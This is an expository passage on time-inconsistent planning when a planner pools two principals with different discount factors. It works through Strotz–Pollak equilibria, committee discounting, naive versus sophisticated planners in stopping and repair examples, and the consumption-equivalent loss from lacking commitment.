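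Huang, Nguyen-Huu and Zhou (2019), in *General Stopping Behaviors of Naïve and Non-Committed Sophisticated Agents*, describe an agent that reasons about what its future selves will do, improves its plan accordingly, then reasons about the improved plan, and so on. They prove that one round is enough for a class of stopping problems with a single randomly moving quantity, such as an asset price. Their detailed examples involve people who misjudge probabilities, not pooled discount rates.

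In the stock example, learning would improve the planner's forecasts without changing its draws. The planner would stop expecting to draw 14% next time, but it would still draw a sixth now, because under logarithmic utility the best amount to leave later planners does not depend on how they divide it.

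## What does a planner do when it foresees its own revisions?

A sophisticated planner foresees its own changes of mind but cannot bind itself. Strotz advised such a planner to choose the best of the plans it would actually carry out. Robert Pollak in 1968, and Bezalel Peleg and Menahem Yaari in 1973, formulated this advice as a game, as Possamaï and Rossato recount in *Variance strikes back* (2025).

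The players in the game are the planner's successive selves, one for each date. Each controls only the action at its own date and judges the future by the pooled objective with its original weights. Edmund Phelps and Pollak used a game of this kind in 1968 to study national saving, with generations as the players.

The game's solution is the Strotz–Pollak equilibrium. In the stock example, a rule for acting specifies a draw for every date and every amount of stock that might be left. The rule is an equilibrium if, at every date t and for every remaining stock S, the draw c that it specifies maximizes

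ln c + D(1) ln c_{t+1} + D(2) ln c_{t+2} + …

where c_{t+1}, c_{t+2} and so on are the draws that the same rule produces from a stock of S − c. The planner at date t cannot change the rule that its successors follow, but it can change how much stock they find.

The condition must hold for every value of S, including amounts that the stock never reaches when everyone follows the rule. Otherwise an equilibrium could depend on a threat that tomorrow's planner would have no reason to carry out, such as refusing to draw anything if today's planner takes too much. Game theorists call this requirement subgame perfection.

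### Working backwards through the stock

Suppose the stock of one unit has to last for three dates, 0, 1 and 2. The planner can find the equilibrium by working backward from date 2.

1. At date 2 there is no later date to save for, so the planner draws everything that is left.
2. At date 1, with a stock S, the planner knows that its successor will draw S − c. It maximizes ln c + 0.7 ln(S − c), and the best draw is S/1.7, or 58.8% of the stock.
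3. At date 0, the planner knows that whatever it leaves will be split 58.8% to 41.2% over the next two dates. Its objective is therefore ln c + (0.7 + 0.53) ln(1 − c) plus a constant, and the best draw is 1/2.23, or 44.8%.

The three draws are 0.448, 0.324 and 0.227. If the planner at date 0 could bind its successor, it would make the successor draw 0.314 instead of 0.324. Since it can't, it chooses its own draw expecting the successor to draw 0.324.

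With more dates, the same steps imply that the planner draws a share equal to one divided by the sum of the pooled discount weights over the remaining dates, including today.

| Dates left, including today | Sum of the weights | Share of the stock drawn today |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 100% |
| 2 | 1.7 | 58.8% |
| 3 | 2.23 | 44.8% |
| 4 | 2.657 | 37.6% |
| 10 | 4.256 | 23.5% |
| 20 | 5.392 | 18.5% |
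| 50 | 5.974 | 16.7% |

The weights over an endless future sum to 6, so as the horizon lengthens the rule becomes "spend one sixth of what remains". We can also check this rule without a last date. If every later planner draws a fixed share of what it finds, leaving 1% more stock today makes every later draw 1% larger. The weights on the later dates sum to 5, so today's planner maximizes ln c + 5 ln(S − c), and the answer is S/6. One sixth is therefore the best response to a series of successors who all draw one sixth. (It is also what the naive planner draws, a coincidence of logarithmic utility that Pollak pointed out in 1968.)

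A planner doing this calculation has to track the stock's value to each principal separately, because it discounts the two values at different rates. Under the one-sixth rule, a stock S is worth 10 ln S to the patient principal and 2 ln S to the impatient one, leaving out constants. Tomorrow's planner gives each a weight of one half and values the stock at 6 ln S. Today's planner, one period earlier, values the same stock at ½ × 0.9 × 10 ln S + ½ × 0.5 × 2 ln S, which is 5 ln S. With a single discount factor, one value function would serve every date, and today's planner would only have to discount it. *Here, there and everywhere* (Possamaï and Rodriguez Polo, 2026) describes the same requirement for a much wider class of problems, in which a family of values replaces the single value function.

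Foresight matters more when the choice is all or nothing. In the repair example, where the price keeps rising, paying one period later always looks slightly cheaper to the planner than paying now, while paying two periods later looks more expensive. A naive planner therefore keeps putting off payment until the deadline at date 10. A sophisticated planner reasons backward from date 10, when it has to pay. At date 9 it would wait, since that delays payment by only one period. At date 8 it would pay, because it knows that waiting means paying two periods later, at date 10. The pattern repeats back to the start. The planner would pay at any even date and wait at any odd one, so it pays at date 0. If the deadline were date 11, it would wait at date 0 and pay at date 1.

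### A new committee at every moment

In *Discounting by committee*, Millner and Heal (2018) solve the game for a public asset such as a fishery or a sovereign wealth fund. The asset S earns a return r, and a new committee decides at every moment how fast to consume it. The members disagree only about how quickly to discount the future. Member i has a weight w_i and a discount rate ρ_i, the continuous-time counterpart of a discount factor. Factors of 0.9 and 0.5 correspond to rates of 10.5% and 69.3% per period. Each committee maximizes the weighted sum of its members' objectives and correctly predicts what later committees will do.

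In equilibrium, every committee consumes the same proportion of the asset, so that C = A·S. With logarithmic utility, the value of A follows from a short argument. If the committee consumes one unit less, later committees find more stock, and since each consumes a fixed proportion of it, consumption is higher by the fraction 1/S for ever after. Someone with a discount rate of ρ values a permanent 1% rise in consumption at 1%/ρ, so the gain to the committee is Σ(w_i/ρ_i)/S. The unit it gives up is worth 1/C. Setting the two equal gives

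A = 1/Σ(w_i/ρ_i).

The committees therefore behave like one person whose discount rate is the weighted harmonic mean of the members' rates. For the patient and impatient principals with equal weights, this is 18.3%, compared with an ordinary average of 39.9%. Low rates count for more because a patient member has a larger stake in everything that happens later. With r = 0, the stock falls by 16.7% per period, almost exactly as in the version with separate dates. The one-sixth rule is also a harmonic mean of the 10% and 50% that the two principals would draw alone.

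Equal weights are reasonable, but Millner and Heal prefer weights proportional to the discount rates, because every member then contributes equally to the total when consumption is constant over time. With these weights, the harmonic mean becomes the ordinary average of the rates. In the stock example, the equivalent weights are one sixth and five sixths, the same weights that keep either principal from gaining by misstating a discount rate under the committed plan. Every planner then draws 30%, halfway between 10% and 50%.

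For other utility functions, let η be the elasticity of marginal utility, which measures how fast an extra unit of consumption loses value as consumption rises. Logarithmic utility is the case η = 1. The equilibrium condition is

Σ w_i A/(ρ_i + (η − 1)(r − A)) = 1.

If η is at least 1, exactly one value of A solves this while keeping every denominator positive. The committees then behave like a single person who discounts at r + η(A − r). With η = 2 and equal weights, the two principals give A = 6.9% when r is zero, so the equivalent discount rate is 13.8%. If r rises to 5%, the equivalent rate rises to 15.1%. Millner and Heal prove that this rate increases with r whenever η is above 1. A higher return makes saving more attractive, but less so to a committee than to a person in control of their own future, because the committee expects its successors to spend the proceeds too fast.

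The match with a single person depends on the asset earning a constant return. Ekeland and Lazrak find that when the return falls as capital accumulates, the equilibrium path may be one that no person with a constant discount rate would choose.

Each committee does the best it can, but all of them regard the outcome as inefficient. In the stock example, if every planner from now on draws the same share a, today's planner values this at 6 ln a + 46 ln(1 − a) plus a term that depends only on the stock, where 46 is the sum of t × D(t) over all dates. The best common share is 6/52, or 11.5%. Every planner would rather that it and all its successors drew 11.5% than 16.7%. But each planner would still do best by drawing 16.7% itself, even if its successors drew 11.5%. Millner and Heal prove more generally that, for any weights, if η is at least 1, the committees would all prefer the plan of someone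 more patient than the person whose plan they end up following. Millner and Heal therefore go on to ask whether voting would serve committees better.

### One planner, many incarnations

In the committee model, everyone shares the same consumption. Drugeon and Wigniolle (2017), in *On Time-Consistent Collective Choice with Heterogeneous Quasi-Hyperbolic Discounting*, instead let a planner divide consumption among people who have different discount factors and may also be present-biased. They treat the planner as a sequence of incarnations. Each is in charge for one period, cares about people's objectives as they stand in that period, and can base its decisions only on the current stock of capital.

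They solve the model for logarithmic utility and a technology in which capital K produces K^α for the next period, with α between 0 and 1. Each incarnation divides total consumption in proportion to the weights. With equal weights, everyone consumes the same amount at every date, regardless of patience. *On time-consistent policy rules for heterogeneous discounting programs* also finds this. In the stock example, each principal would receive a twelfth of the remaining stock at every date, whereas under the committed plan the impatient principal's portion shrinks to almost nothing.

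If nobody is present-biased, the incarnations save like one person whose discount factor is a weighted average of everyone's. The weight on person i is proportional to w_i/(1 − αδ_i), where δ_i is that person's discount factor. For factors of 0.9 and 0.5 and equal weights, the average is 0.717 when α is one third. As α approaches 1, the average approaches 0.833 and the planner's spending approaches one sixth of what it has. The incarnations' capital settles between the levels that the most and least patient people would choose, whereas a committed planner's would eventually settle at the most patient person's level. Drugeon and Wigniolle have no proof that an equilibrium exists outside this special case. They derive the equilibrium's general properties by assuming that the value of capital to later incarnations is a smooth function with the usual shape.

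### When no rule works

An equilibrium can fail to exist even in a simple problem. Suppose the repair's price stays at 1 and there is no deadline, but every date of delay causes the principals a loss of 0.29. The planner now faces the same situation at every date, so it is natural to look for a rule that prescribes the same action each time, but neither always paying nor always waiting is an equilibrium. If the rule is to pay, waiting one date costs 0.29 + 0.7 = 0.99, which is less than 1, so today's planner would rather wait. If the rule is to wait, nobody ever pays and the losses add up to 0.29 × 6 = 1.74, so today's planner would rather pay.

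If the rule may depend on the date, paying at even dates and waiting at odd ones is an equilibrium, and so is the reverse. If the planner may randomize, paying with a probability of about 79% at each date is also an equilibrium, because the planner then expects to do equally well by paying or waiting.

Peleg and Yaari constructed a problem with a finite horizon that has no equilibrium in rules based only on the current state. Ekeland and Lazrak, who report the example, add that Steven Goldman later proved that equilibria exist in such problems if the rule may depend on past choices, and that Christopher Harris did the same for infinite horizons. *The Optimal Equilibrium for Time-Inconsistent Stopping Problems* (2017) finds a similar contrast for decisions about when to stop, with exactly one equilibrium when the horizon is finite but possibly none when it is infinite. An equilibrium does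 exist in the infinite case if the discount function satisfies a condition, which holds under growing patience and therefore for D(t). That result does not cover the repair, because the planner bears a loss at every date of waiting, not just a single payoff on stopping.

In the committee model, the equilibrium condition can have no solution when η is below 1. For example, if η is 0.5 and the two principals have equal weights, no proportion A satisfies the condition when the asset earns more than about 21% per period. At such returns, the patient principal alone would have no best plan either, because saving a little longer would always look better, so the disagreement is not really the cause. Millner and Heal note this and restrict the rest of their analysis to η of at least 1.

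### When several rules work

The stock example has many equilibria if planners can react to past draws. Suppose that each planner draws 11.5% as long as all its predecessors have done so, and that once anyone has drawn a different share, everyone draws one sixth from then on. A planner that departs expects its successors to draw one sixth, so its own best draw is also one sixth. It then gets the value of the one-sixth rule, which is lower than that of the 11.5% rule, so it does not depart. The same threat can sustain any constant share from about 7.5% up to one sixth. The planners need to remember only whether anyone has broken the pattern.

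There can also be several equilibria when the rule depends only on the current state. *Investment and Consumption without Commitment* (2007) notes that Per Krusell and Anthony Smith found more than one in a standard growth model whose planner is present-biased. The saving rules in their equilibria jump at certain levels of capital, but multiple equilibria don't require such jumps. Ekeland and Lazrak find a continuum of equilibria with smooth rules, for a discount function that, like D(t), mixes two constant rates. The economy can settle at any level of capital within an interval, depending on which rule successive governments expect one another to follow. The interval shrinks to a point when the two rates are equal. Their earlier paper, *Being serious about non-commitment* (2006), reports that the long-run level of capital changes little when discounting is close to a constant rate.

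So knowing that a planner is sophisticated does not always tell us what it will do. We also need to know which rule it expects its successors to follow, and its own objective does not determine that.

Economists usually choose among the equilibria by giving the problem a last date and then moving that date further and further away. Millner and Heal get a single answer this way. The method works in the stock example because the last planner uses up whatever is left, regardless of what its predecessors did. The planner before it therefore has no punishment to fear, and neither does any earlier planner. Only the one-sixth rule survives, and with 50 dates to go the share the planner draws is already within a tenth of a percentage point of one-sixth.

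In both versions of the repair, the planner's first action depends on whether the number of dates before the deadline is odd or even, so moving the deadline further away never produces a single answer. Ekeland and Lazrak object that some studies avoid the question of multiple equilibria by assuming that an equilibrium must be the limit of finite-horizon ones. They prefer the equilibrium that no later government would want to replace, which in their model is the one that leads to the most capital.

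Wei and Yong (2025), in *A Time-Inconsistent Stochastic Optimal Control Problem in an Infinite Time Horizon*, deal with the missing last player differently, by assuming that the discount function becomes exactly exponential for delays beyond some long period T. The planner then solves an ordinary problem for everything beyond T and works backwards from there. D(t) nearly meets this assumption, since the impatient principal accounts for only 0.3% of it at a delay of ten periods. Wei and Yong justify the assumption by saying that people become rational after a long time. That is harder to defend for pooled principals, because when date T arrives, the planner resets its weights and is as inconsistent about the near future as before. It will therefore not carry out the ordinary solution that its predecessor counted on.

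Another approach is to look directly for a rule that is the planner's best choice now if its later selves will follow the same rule. *Periodic portfolio selection with quasi-hyperbolic discounting* (Hamaguchi and Tse, 2024) does this for a present-biased fund manager whose clients review performance at regular intervals with no final date. This approach finds equilibria without a last player, but it does not by itself determine which to choose if there are several.

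### What if there is no next date?

When time is continuous, there is always a third planner between any two, so no planner has an immediate successor to work backwards from. A planner that controls only a single instant also has no effect on the stock, so every rule would count as a best response. To solve this, Ekeland and Lazrak let the planner control its successors for a short time ε, then let ε shrink to zero. *Equilibria for Time-inconsistent Regular-singular Control Problems with Non-exponential Discount* (2026) credits them and Traian Pirvu with the first precise definition of this kind.

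Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Equilibrium under Time-Inconsistency*, write the definition in one line. Let J(x; π) be the planner's objective when the current state is x and everyone follows the rule π. Then π* is an equilibrium if, for every state x and every alternative π′,

limsup_{ε→0} [J(x; π′ for a time ε, then π*) − J(x; π*)]/ε ≤ 0.

In words, a planner that departs from the rule for a moment gains nothing per unit of time. In the committee model with logarithmic utility, consuming at a rate C instead of AS for a short time ε changes the objective by about ε times

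ln C − ln(AS) − (C − AS) × Σ(w_i/ρ_i)/S.

When A = 1/Σ(w_i/ρ_i), this expression is zero at C = AS and negative for any other C, so the harmonic-mean rule passes.

But the definition is weak, because it ignores gains that shrink faster than ε. Possamaï and Rossato point out that a rule may pass only because the planner's gain is flat at that point, and that the planner may still want to depart from it. The harmonic-mean rule is an example. With r = 0, it makes consumption fall at 18.3% per period. A planner that really controlled the next stretch of time would want consumption to fall at 39.9%, the ordinary average of the two rates. Its gain from departing in this way is proportional to ε³, which is positive for every ε but vanishes when we divide by ε and take the limit.

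Researchers have therefore proposed stricter definitions. A strong equilibrium allows no gain from departures over short enough periods. Xue Dong He and Zhao Li Jiang showed in 2021 that strong equilibria do not always exist, and suggested an intermediate notion, the regular equilibrium. *Closed-loop strong equilibria for time-inconsistent control problems with higher-order moments* (2025) examines whether equilibria found under the weaker definition are also strong when investors care about the variance and higher moments of their returns. None of this affects a planner that acts at separate dates. Possamaï and Rossato note that researchers largely agree on the definition for that case. In the committee model, nobody can obtain the extra gain, since each committee holds power for only an instant.

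Proving that a continuous-time equilibrium exists has been just as difficult. The usual method is to write down an equation that the equilibrium values must satisfy and to find a smooth solution, but researchers have managed this only in particular models, typically by guessing the form of the answer. Wang and colleagues avoid the need for a smooth solution. They first add a bonus for randomizing, which makes the planner's best response vary smoothly with its expectations and allows them to prove that an equilibrium exists. They then shrink the bonus to zero and show that the equilibria converge to an equilibrium of the original problem. (The result also bears on algorithms that learn from data, which often use the same bonus.)

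The limiting equilibrium may still involve randomizing, as in the version of the repair without a deadline. The theorem also requires that rewards be bounded, that the state evolve with random noise, and that the planner influence only the direction in which the state drifts, not the size of the noise. The stock example fails the first two conditions because logarithmic utility is unbounded and the stock evolves without noise. A direct calculation gives its equilibrium.

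## Is a planner that foresees its revisions better off than one that does not?

Foresight does not always leave the principals better off. In the stock example it changes nothing, because the sophisticated and naive planners both draw a sixth of what remains. Pollak showed more generally that under logarithmic utility the two planners follow the same path, whatever the discount weights.

To see why, suppose a planner with stock S draws c and expects later planners to divide the rest so that a fraction k_t of it goes to date t. The draw at date t will be k_t(S − c), and its logarithm is ln k_t + ln(S − c). The planner's objective is therefore

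ln c + 5 ln(S − c) + [D(1) ln k_1 + D(2) ln k_2 + …].

The fractions appear only in the bracket, which does not contain c, so a planner that is wrong about every fraction still has S/6 as its best draw. The naive planner expects the fractions that it would choose itself, so it overestimates the bracket, but this does not change how much it draws.

*Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency* reports that Donaldson and Selden showed in 1981 that one unchanging objective can also produce the common plan. In the stock example, this is the objective of a single person with a discount factor of 5/6. Someone who sees only the draws therefore cannot tell the naive planner, the sophisticated planner and this person apart. Borissov, Pakhnin and Wendner write in *The Neoclassical Growth Model with Time-Inconsistent Decision Making and Perfect Foresight* (2021) that the consumer in Robert Barro's 1999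 growth model is naive, but that many later authors took the consumer to be sophisticated, perhaps because it spends a constant share of its wealth.

### When utility is not logarithmic

Logarithmic utility is the case η = 1, where η is the elasticity of marginal utility. *Who Saves More, the Naive or the Sophisticated Agent?* (Groneck, Ludwig and Zimper, 2024) extends Pollak's result to other values of η, for a stock that has to last a finite number of dates. The sophisticated planner saves at least as large a share as the naive one at every date if η is above 1, and no larger a share if η is below 1. The discount weights affect the size of the gap but not which planner saves more.

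This is surprising if one expects a planner that understands its present bias to save more to make up for it. Groneck and colleagues consider that intuition flawed because it depends on the planner's successors being naive, when they are as sophisticated as the planner itself.

Whether a sophisticated planner saves more or less than a naive one depends on η. A naive planner expects its successors to divide the remaining stock in the way it likes best. A sophisticated planner knows that they will divide it in a way it likes less, so each unit it leaves yields less future value, as if savings earned a lower return. A lower return makes saving less worthwhile, but it also means that the planner has to save more to secure a given level of later consumption. The second effect is stronger when η is above 1, so the sophisticated planner saves more than the naive one, and it saves less when η is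 below 1. With logarithmic utility, the effects cancel and both planners save the same amount.

In the stock example with η = 2, the naive planner draws 6.9% of the stock at each date and the sophisticated one draws 6.7%. With η = 0.5, the shares are 39.1% and 41.3%. The planner at date 0 wants its successors to save more than they do, so whichever planner draws less does better by the date-0 pooled objective. By that measure, foresight is equivalent to 3.7% more consumption at every date when η is 2, and to 0.9% less when η is 0.5.

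Published estimates of η range from about 0.5 to 2, so they don't settle which case applies. Groneck and colleagues calibrate a model of a person's working life and retirement to this range. With η = 2, the two types' consumption differs by 0.8% at the start of life and 1.4% at the end, but with η = 0.5 the differences are very large.

The result also holds if savings earn a risky return and the planner chooses how to invest them. It fails if future income is uncertain or borrowing is limited, because the share that a planner consumes then depends on its wealth. A sophisticated planner can therefore influence its successor's share by leaving the successor more or less wealth, while a naive planner sees no reason to try. Even Pollak's equality can then fail. Salanié and Treich claimed in 2006 that it holds in a three-period problem with uncertain income in the last period, but Groneck and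 colleagues show that it does not.

### A cost that grows

The two planners differ more sharply when they must time a single action. In *Doing It Now or Later*, O'Donoghue and Rabin (1999) study a person who must do something exactly once and can only choose between doing it now and waiting at each date. In one of their examples, an employee has four Saturdays to write a report, and writing it means missing that day's film. The films get better each week and are worth 3, 5, 8 and 13. An employee who counts all dates equally writes the report in the first week. One who counts everything later at half its value writes it in the second week if sophisticated, but in the fourth if naive, and so misses the best film.

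The repair that both principals must pay for has the same structure. Let its deadline be date 4, so that it costs 1, 1.4, 1.96, 2.744 or 3.842, depending on the date. Because the growth rate is constant, one row of figures tells a planner at any date how a delay compares with acting at once:

| Periods of delay | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Growth in the amount | 1 | 1.4 | 1.96 | 2.744 | 3.842 |
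| Pooled discount weight D(t) | 1 | 0.7 | 0.53 | 0.427 | 0.359 |
| Product | 1 | 0.98 | 1.039 | 1.172 | 1.380 |

The committed planner picks the lowest product and pays at date 1. The naive planner compares paying now with paying at the cheapest later date, while the sophisticated planner compares it with paying at the date when its successors would actually pay.

| Date | Cost now | Cheapest later date, as seen now | Naive planner | Cost if it waits, as seen now | Sophisticated planner |
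| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 0.98 (date 1) | waits | 1.039 (date 2) | pays |
| 1 | 1.4 | 1.372 (date 2) | waits | 1.372 (date 2) | would wait |
| 2 | 1.96 | 1.921 (date 3) | waits | 2.036 (date 4) | would pay |
| 3 | 2.744 | 2.689 (date 4) | waits | 2.689 (date 4) | would wait |
| 4 | 3.842 | – | pays | – | would pay |

Here foresight helps. By the date-0 pooled objective, the sophisticated planner's cost is 1.00, just above the committed planner's 0.98, and the naive planner's is 1.38. But the principals do not agree about any of this:

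| Planner | Date of payment | Pooled cost | Cost to the patient principal | Cost to the impatient principal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sophisticated | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Committed | 1 | 0.98 | 1.26 | 0.70 |
| Naive | 4 | 1.38 | 2.52 | 0.24 |

The sophisticated planner makes the same choices as the patient principal would alone, the naive planner makes the same choices as the impatient principal would alone, and only the committed planner compromises between the two.

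The sophisticated planner pays even earlier than the committed one, because it knows that its successor at date 1 would not keep to the plan. O'Donoghue and Rabin give an example of the same overshooting, in which a student has to write a paper over a weekend full of televised sport. The student would do best to write it on Saturday, but foresees putting it off until Sunday when Saturday comes, and so writes a worse paper on Friday night.

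O'Donoghue and Rabin prove that the sophisticated person never acts later than the naive one in tasks of this kind. Sarver (2024) explains why in *Naive Quasi-Hyperbolic Discounting*. A naive person acts only if acting now beats acting on every later date, while a sophisticated person needs it to beat only the date on which they would otherwise do the task. The argument doesn't depend on how either person discounts, so it also covers the pooled planner.

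Partial foresight does not always produce behaviour between that of full foresight and no foresight. In Sarver's version of the report example, the employee gives later values half weight but may expect to give them more in future decisions. An employee who expects a weight of 0.65 puts the report off to the fourth week. One who expects 0.62 writes it in the first week, earlier than an employee who correctly expects 0.5 and writes it in the second.

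### A prize that grows

This example replaces the cost with a prize that both principals enjoy. The planner can take it once, at date 0, 1, 2 or 3, when it is worth 1, 1.4, 1.96 or 2.744 respectively. The products in the first table still apply, but the planner now wants the highest, so the committed planner waits until date 3, for a pooled value of 1.172.

| Date | Prize now | Best later date, as seen now | Naive planner | Value if it waits, as seen now | Sophisticated planner |
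| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 1.172 (date 3) | waits | 0.98 (date 1) | takes it |
| 1 | 1.4 | 1.454 (date 3) | waits | 1.372 (date 2) | would take it |
| 2 | 1.96 | 1.921 (date 3) | takes it | 1.921 (date 3) | would take it |
| 3 | 2.744 | – | – | – | would take it |

The sophisticated planner reasons backward. At date 2, it would rather have 1.96 now than 2.744 one period later. Knowing this, the planner at date 1 expects no more than 1.96 from waiting, and prefers to take 1.4 now. The planner at date 0 therefore expects to get 1.4 at date 1 if it waits, which it values at 0.98, so it takes 1 immediately. The naive planner waits until date 2 because it wrongly believes that it will hold out until date 3.

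| Planner | Date of taking the prize | Pooled value | Value to the patient principal | Value to the impatient principal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Committed | 3 | 1.172 | 2.00 | 0.34 |
| Naive | 2 | 1.039 | 1.59 | 0.49 |
| Sophisticated | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Foresight makes the planner act earlier in both cases, which benefits the patient principal when the cost is growing and the impatient one when the prize is growing. The patient principal wants to incur costs early and take prizes late, while the impatient principal would take the growing prize at date 0 if it could decide alone.

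The loss from foresight grows with the horizon. If each planner could take the prize at any date up to 10, the committed planner would get a pooled value of 5.06, and the naive planner would get 4.02 by taking it at date 9. The sophisticated planner would still take it at date 0 and get 1.00. O'Donoghue and Rabin compare this unwinding to the repeated prisoner's dilemma with a known last round, in which players who reason back from the end never cooperate. They suspect that a little uncertainty would soften the result, but warn that the analogy is imperfect because each of the person's selves acts only once and cannot build a reputation.

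The size of each loss depends on the standard used to judge outcomes. O'Donoghue and Rabin take a "long-run" perspective that counts all dates equally, because they regard the pull of the present as a failure of self-control. This is harder to justify for pooled principals, because the impatient principal's low discount factor is a preference it wants the planner to respect, not a lapse. Some comparisons do not need such a standard, though. Every successive planner, applying the pooled objective at its own date, prefers a prize at date 3 to one that its predecessor took at date 0, and would rather the repair had been paid for at date 0 than at date 4.

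Foresight can also help when the planner may take a prize twice, on different dates. The committed planner takes it at dates 2 and 3, for a pooled value of 2.211. The naive planner intends to do the same, but at date 1 it prefers to take the first prize immediately, and it takes the second at date 2, for a value of 2.019. The sophisticated planner foresees that if it takes one prize at date 0, it will take the other at date 1, for a total of 1.98. If it waits, it will still have two prizes to take at date 1, and it will wait again because taking one then would mean losing the date-3 prize. It therefore gets 2.211, the same as the committed planner. O'Donoghue and Rabin found the same reversal in their own example and concluded that there is no general rule about whom foresight helps once an activity has to be done several times.

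### How bad can it get?

In the network model, repeated postponement can make a naive agent's costs grow exponentially, while an agent that knows its bias b exactly has a total cost of at most b times the minimum. Kleinberg and colleagues prove the sophisticated agent's bound by working backwards from the goal. If the bound holds from every later point, the agent could take the first link of the cheapest route at an apparent cost of b times that link's true cost, and its later selves would then incur at most b times the cost of the rest. Whatever it chooses must look no worse than this, and its true cost is no higher than its apparent cost, so the bound holds at the current point too.

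No smaller bound is possible. An agent with b equal to 2 that can pay 1 today or 1.99 tomorrow will wait and pay almost twice the minimum.

The bound compares the sophisticated agent with the best plan, and the naive agent sometimes does better than the sophisticated one. This example uses the construction of Kleinberg and colleagues, with b = 2. One route costs 100 on the first link and leads to a point where the agent can finish for 1 immediately or for 1.9 one step later. The other route costs nothing at first and then 201.8. The naive agent takes the first route, expecting to finish for 1, but then postpones the last step, which adds 0.9 and brings its total cost to 101.9. The sophisticated agent foresees the postponement, so it assesses the cost of the first route as 2 × 100 + 1.9 = 201.9. It takes the other route, and its total cost of 201.8 is almost twice the naive agent's.

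A sophisticated agent may also accept a project for one reward but turn it down for a larger one. Suppose b is again 2 and the first step of a project costs 3. The agent can then finish immediately at a cost of 3, or wait one step at no cost and finish at a cost of 5.

- If the reward is 9, the agent knows that it would never make the late payment of 5, which would feel like 10. The delay is therefore no temptation, and it starts, since the whole project looks like 6 + 3 = 9.
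- If the reward is 10, it would make the late payment, so it knows that it would delay. The project now looks like 6 + 5 = 11, and the agent refuses to start.

A naive agent offered 10 would start, delay, and finish at a total cost of 8, for a gain of 2.

When the agent collects rewards instead of incurring costs, the ranking of the worst cases reverses, and the naive agent does better. Kleinberg and colleagues show that a naive agent always collects at least 1/b of the highest possible total, while a sophisticated agent may collect a share that shrinks exponentially as the network grows, as with the prize above. O'Donoghue and Rabin prove similar results for a single activity whose costs and rewards cannot exceed some limit. As the bias towards the present becomes very small, the largest possible loss vanishes for sophisticated people facing immediate costs and for naive people facing immediate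 rewards. In the other two cases, people can still lose as much as the limit allows.

The bounds for sophisticated agents assume that the network has no loops and that the agent knows its bias exactly. Like the naive agent's cost ratio, they compare undiscounted totals and allow only for a bias towards the next step, so they do not apply directly to a pooled planner. A similar bound still holds for a task that is done once, at a single cost.

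Suppose that the best date to act, as seen from date 0, is s, when the task costs c, and that the sophisticated planner at s waits, so that the task gets done k periods later at a cost of c′. The planner at s waits only if D(k)c′ is at most c. From date 0, the eventual cost is D(s + k)c′, which is therefore at most

D(s + k) / (D(s) × D(k))

times the committed planner's cost, D(s)c. If a planner before date s acts instead, the bound still holds. It acts because paying then looks cheaper than what would otherwise follow, and since D(t) shrinks more and more slowly, it also looks cheaper from date 0.

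With the two principals and equal weights, the ratio is always below 2. In general it is at most one divided by the weight of the most patient principal, so the smaller that weight, the worse a sophisticated planner can do. The ratio can come close to 2 when the dates are far apart. If the task costs 1 at date 10, 5.7 at date 20, and far more at any other date, the planner at date 10 values the later cost at 0.997, which is less than 1, and waits. Valued from date 0, waiting costs 0.346, while doing the task at date 10 costs 0.175.

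Because of the same ratio, a naive planner that can take a prize once always gets more than half of the committed planner's value. The sophisticated planner has no such guarantee. If the growing prize were available until date 20, the committed planner's value would be about 51 and the sophisticated planner's would still be 1.

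## How much value is lost without commitment, and who bears the loss?

In the stock example, the naive and sophisticated planners draw the same amounts, so one uncommitted path represents both. It uses a sixth of the remaining stock at every date, while the committed plan starts at a sixth and falls towards a tenth. Under the date-0 pooled objective, the committed plan scores −18.48 and the uncommitted path −19.14. A gap of 0.66 in a sum of discounted logarithms is hard to interpret by itself, so economists convert such gaps into consumption.

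The consumption-equivalent loss from lacking commitment is 10.4%. If every draw in the committed plan were cut by that percentage, the planner at date 0 would value the plan the same as the uncommitted path. Both plans scale with the size of the stock, so a planner that can commit does as well with 0.896 units as one that cannot commit does with a full unit.

### A formula for the loss

Under logarithmic utility, the loss depends only on how the two plans spread the stock over time. Let p_t be the share of the original stock that the committed plan spends at date t, and q_t the share that the uncommitted path spends then. Let T be the sum of the pooled discount weights, which is 6 in the example. The committed plan spends in proportion to those weights, so D(t) = T × p_t, and the planner at date 0 values any series of draws at

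T × (p_0 ln c_0 + p_1 ln c_1 + p_2 ln c_2 + …).

The committed plan therefore beats the uncommitted path by T × Σ p_t ln(p_t/q_t). Cutting every draw by a fraction x changes the value of a plan by T ln(1 − x). If the cut exactly cancels the committed plan's advantage, T drops out and

−ln(1 − x) = Σ p_t ln(p_t/q_t).

In the example the sum is 0.1097, which gives x = 10.4%. Information theorists call this sum the relative entropy and use it to measure how far one probability distribution is from another. It is never negative, and it is zero only if the two plans are identical. Since the uncommitted path shrinks at a constant rate, the loss is zero only if D(t) also shrinks at a constant rate, which requires every principal with any weight to have the same discount factor.

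The uncommitted path gains 0.114 through its extra draws at dates 1 to 8 and loses 0.224 through its shortfall from date 9 on. Most of the loss comes from spending too fast on average, and little from failing to taper. If all planners drew a constant 11.5%, the best common share found earlier, the loss would be only 1.9% under the formula.

The loss does not fade with time. At each later date, the planner could do 11.6% better by its own objective with whatever stock is left, if only it could bind its successors from then on. (This is the same gap as the 10.4%, measured from the uncommitted path instead of from the committed plan.)

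With other utility functions, the naive and sophisticated planners lose different amounts. The figures below are for the same stock and two principals, and η is again the elasticity of marginal utility.

| η | Loss, sophisticated planner | Loss, naive planner |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 5.4% | 4.5% |
| 1 (logarithmic) | 10.4% | 10.4% |
| 2 | 7.7% | 11.0% |

### The patient principal pays

The same method works for each principal separately. The two plans stay the same, but the principal's own discount weights, scaled to sum to 1, replace p_t in front of the logarithm. These weights are 0.1 × 0.9^t for the patient principal and 0.5 × 0.5^t for the impatient one.

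| | Σ (own weight) × ln(p_t/q_t) | Effect of losing commitment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Patient principal | 0.154 | loses 14.3% |
| Impatient principal | −0.112 | gains 11.8% |
| Pooled objective | 0.110 | loses 10.4% |

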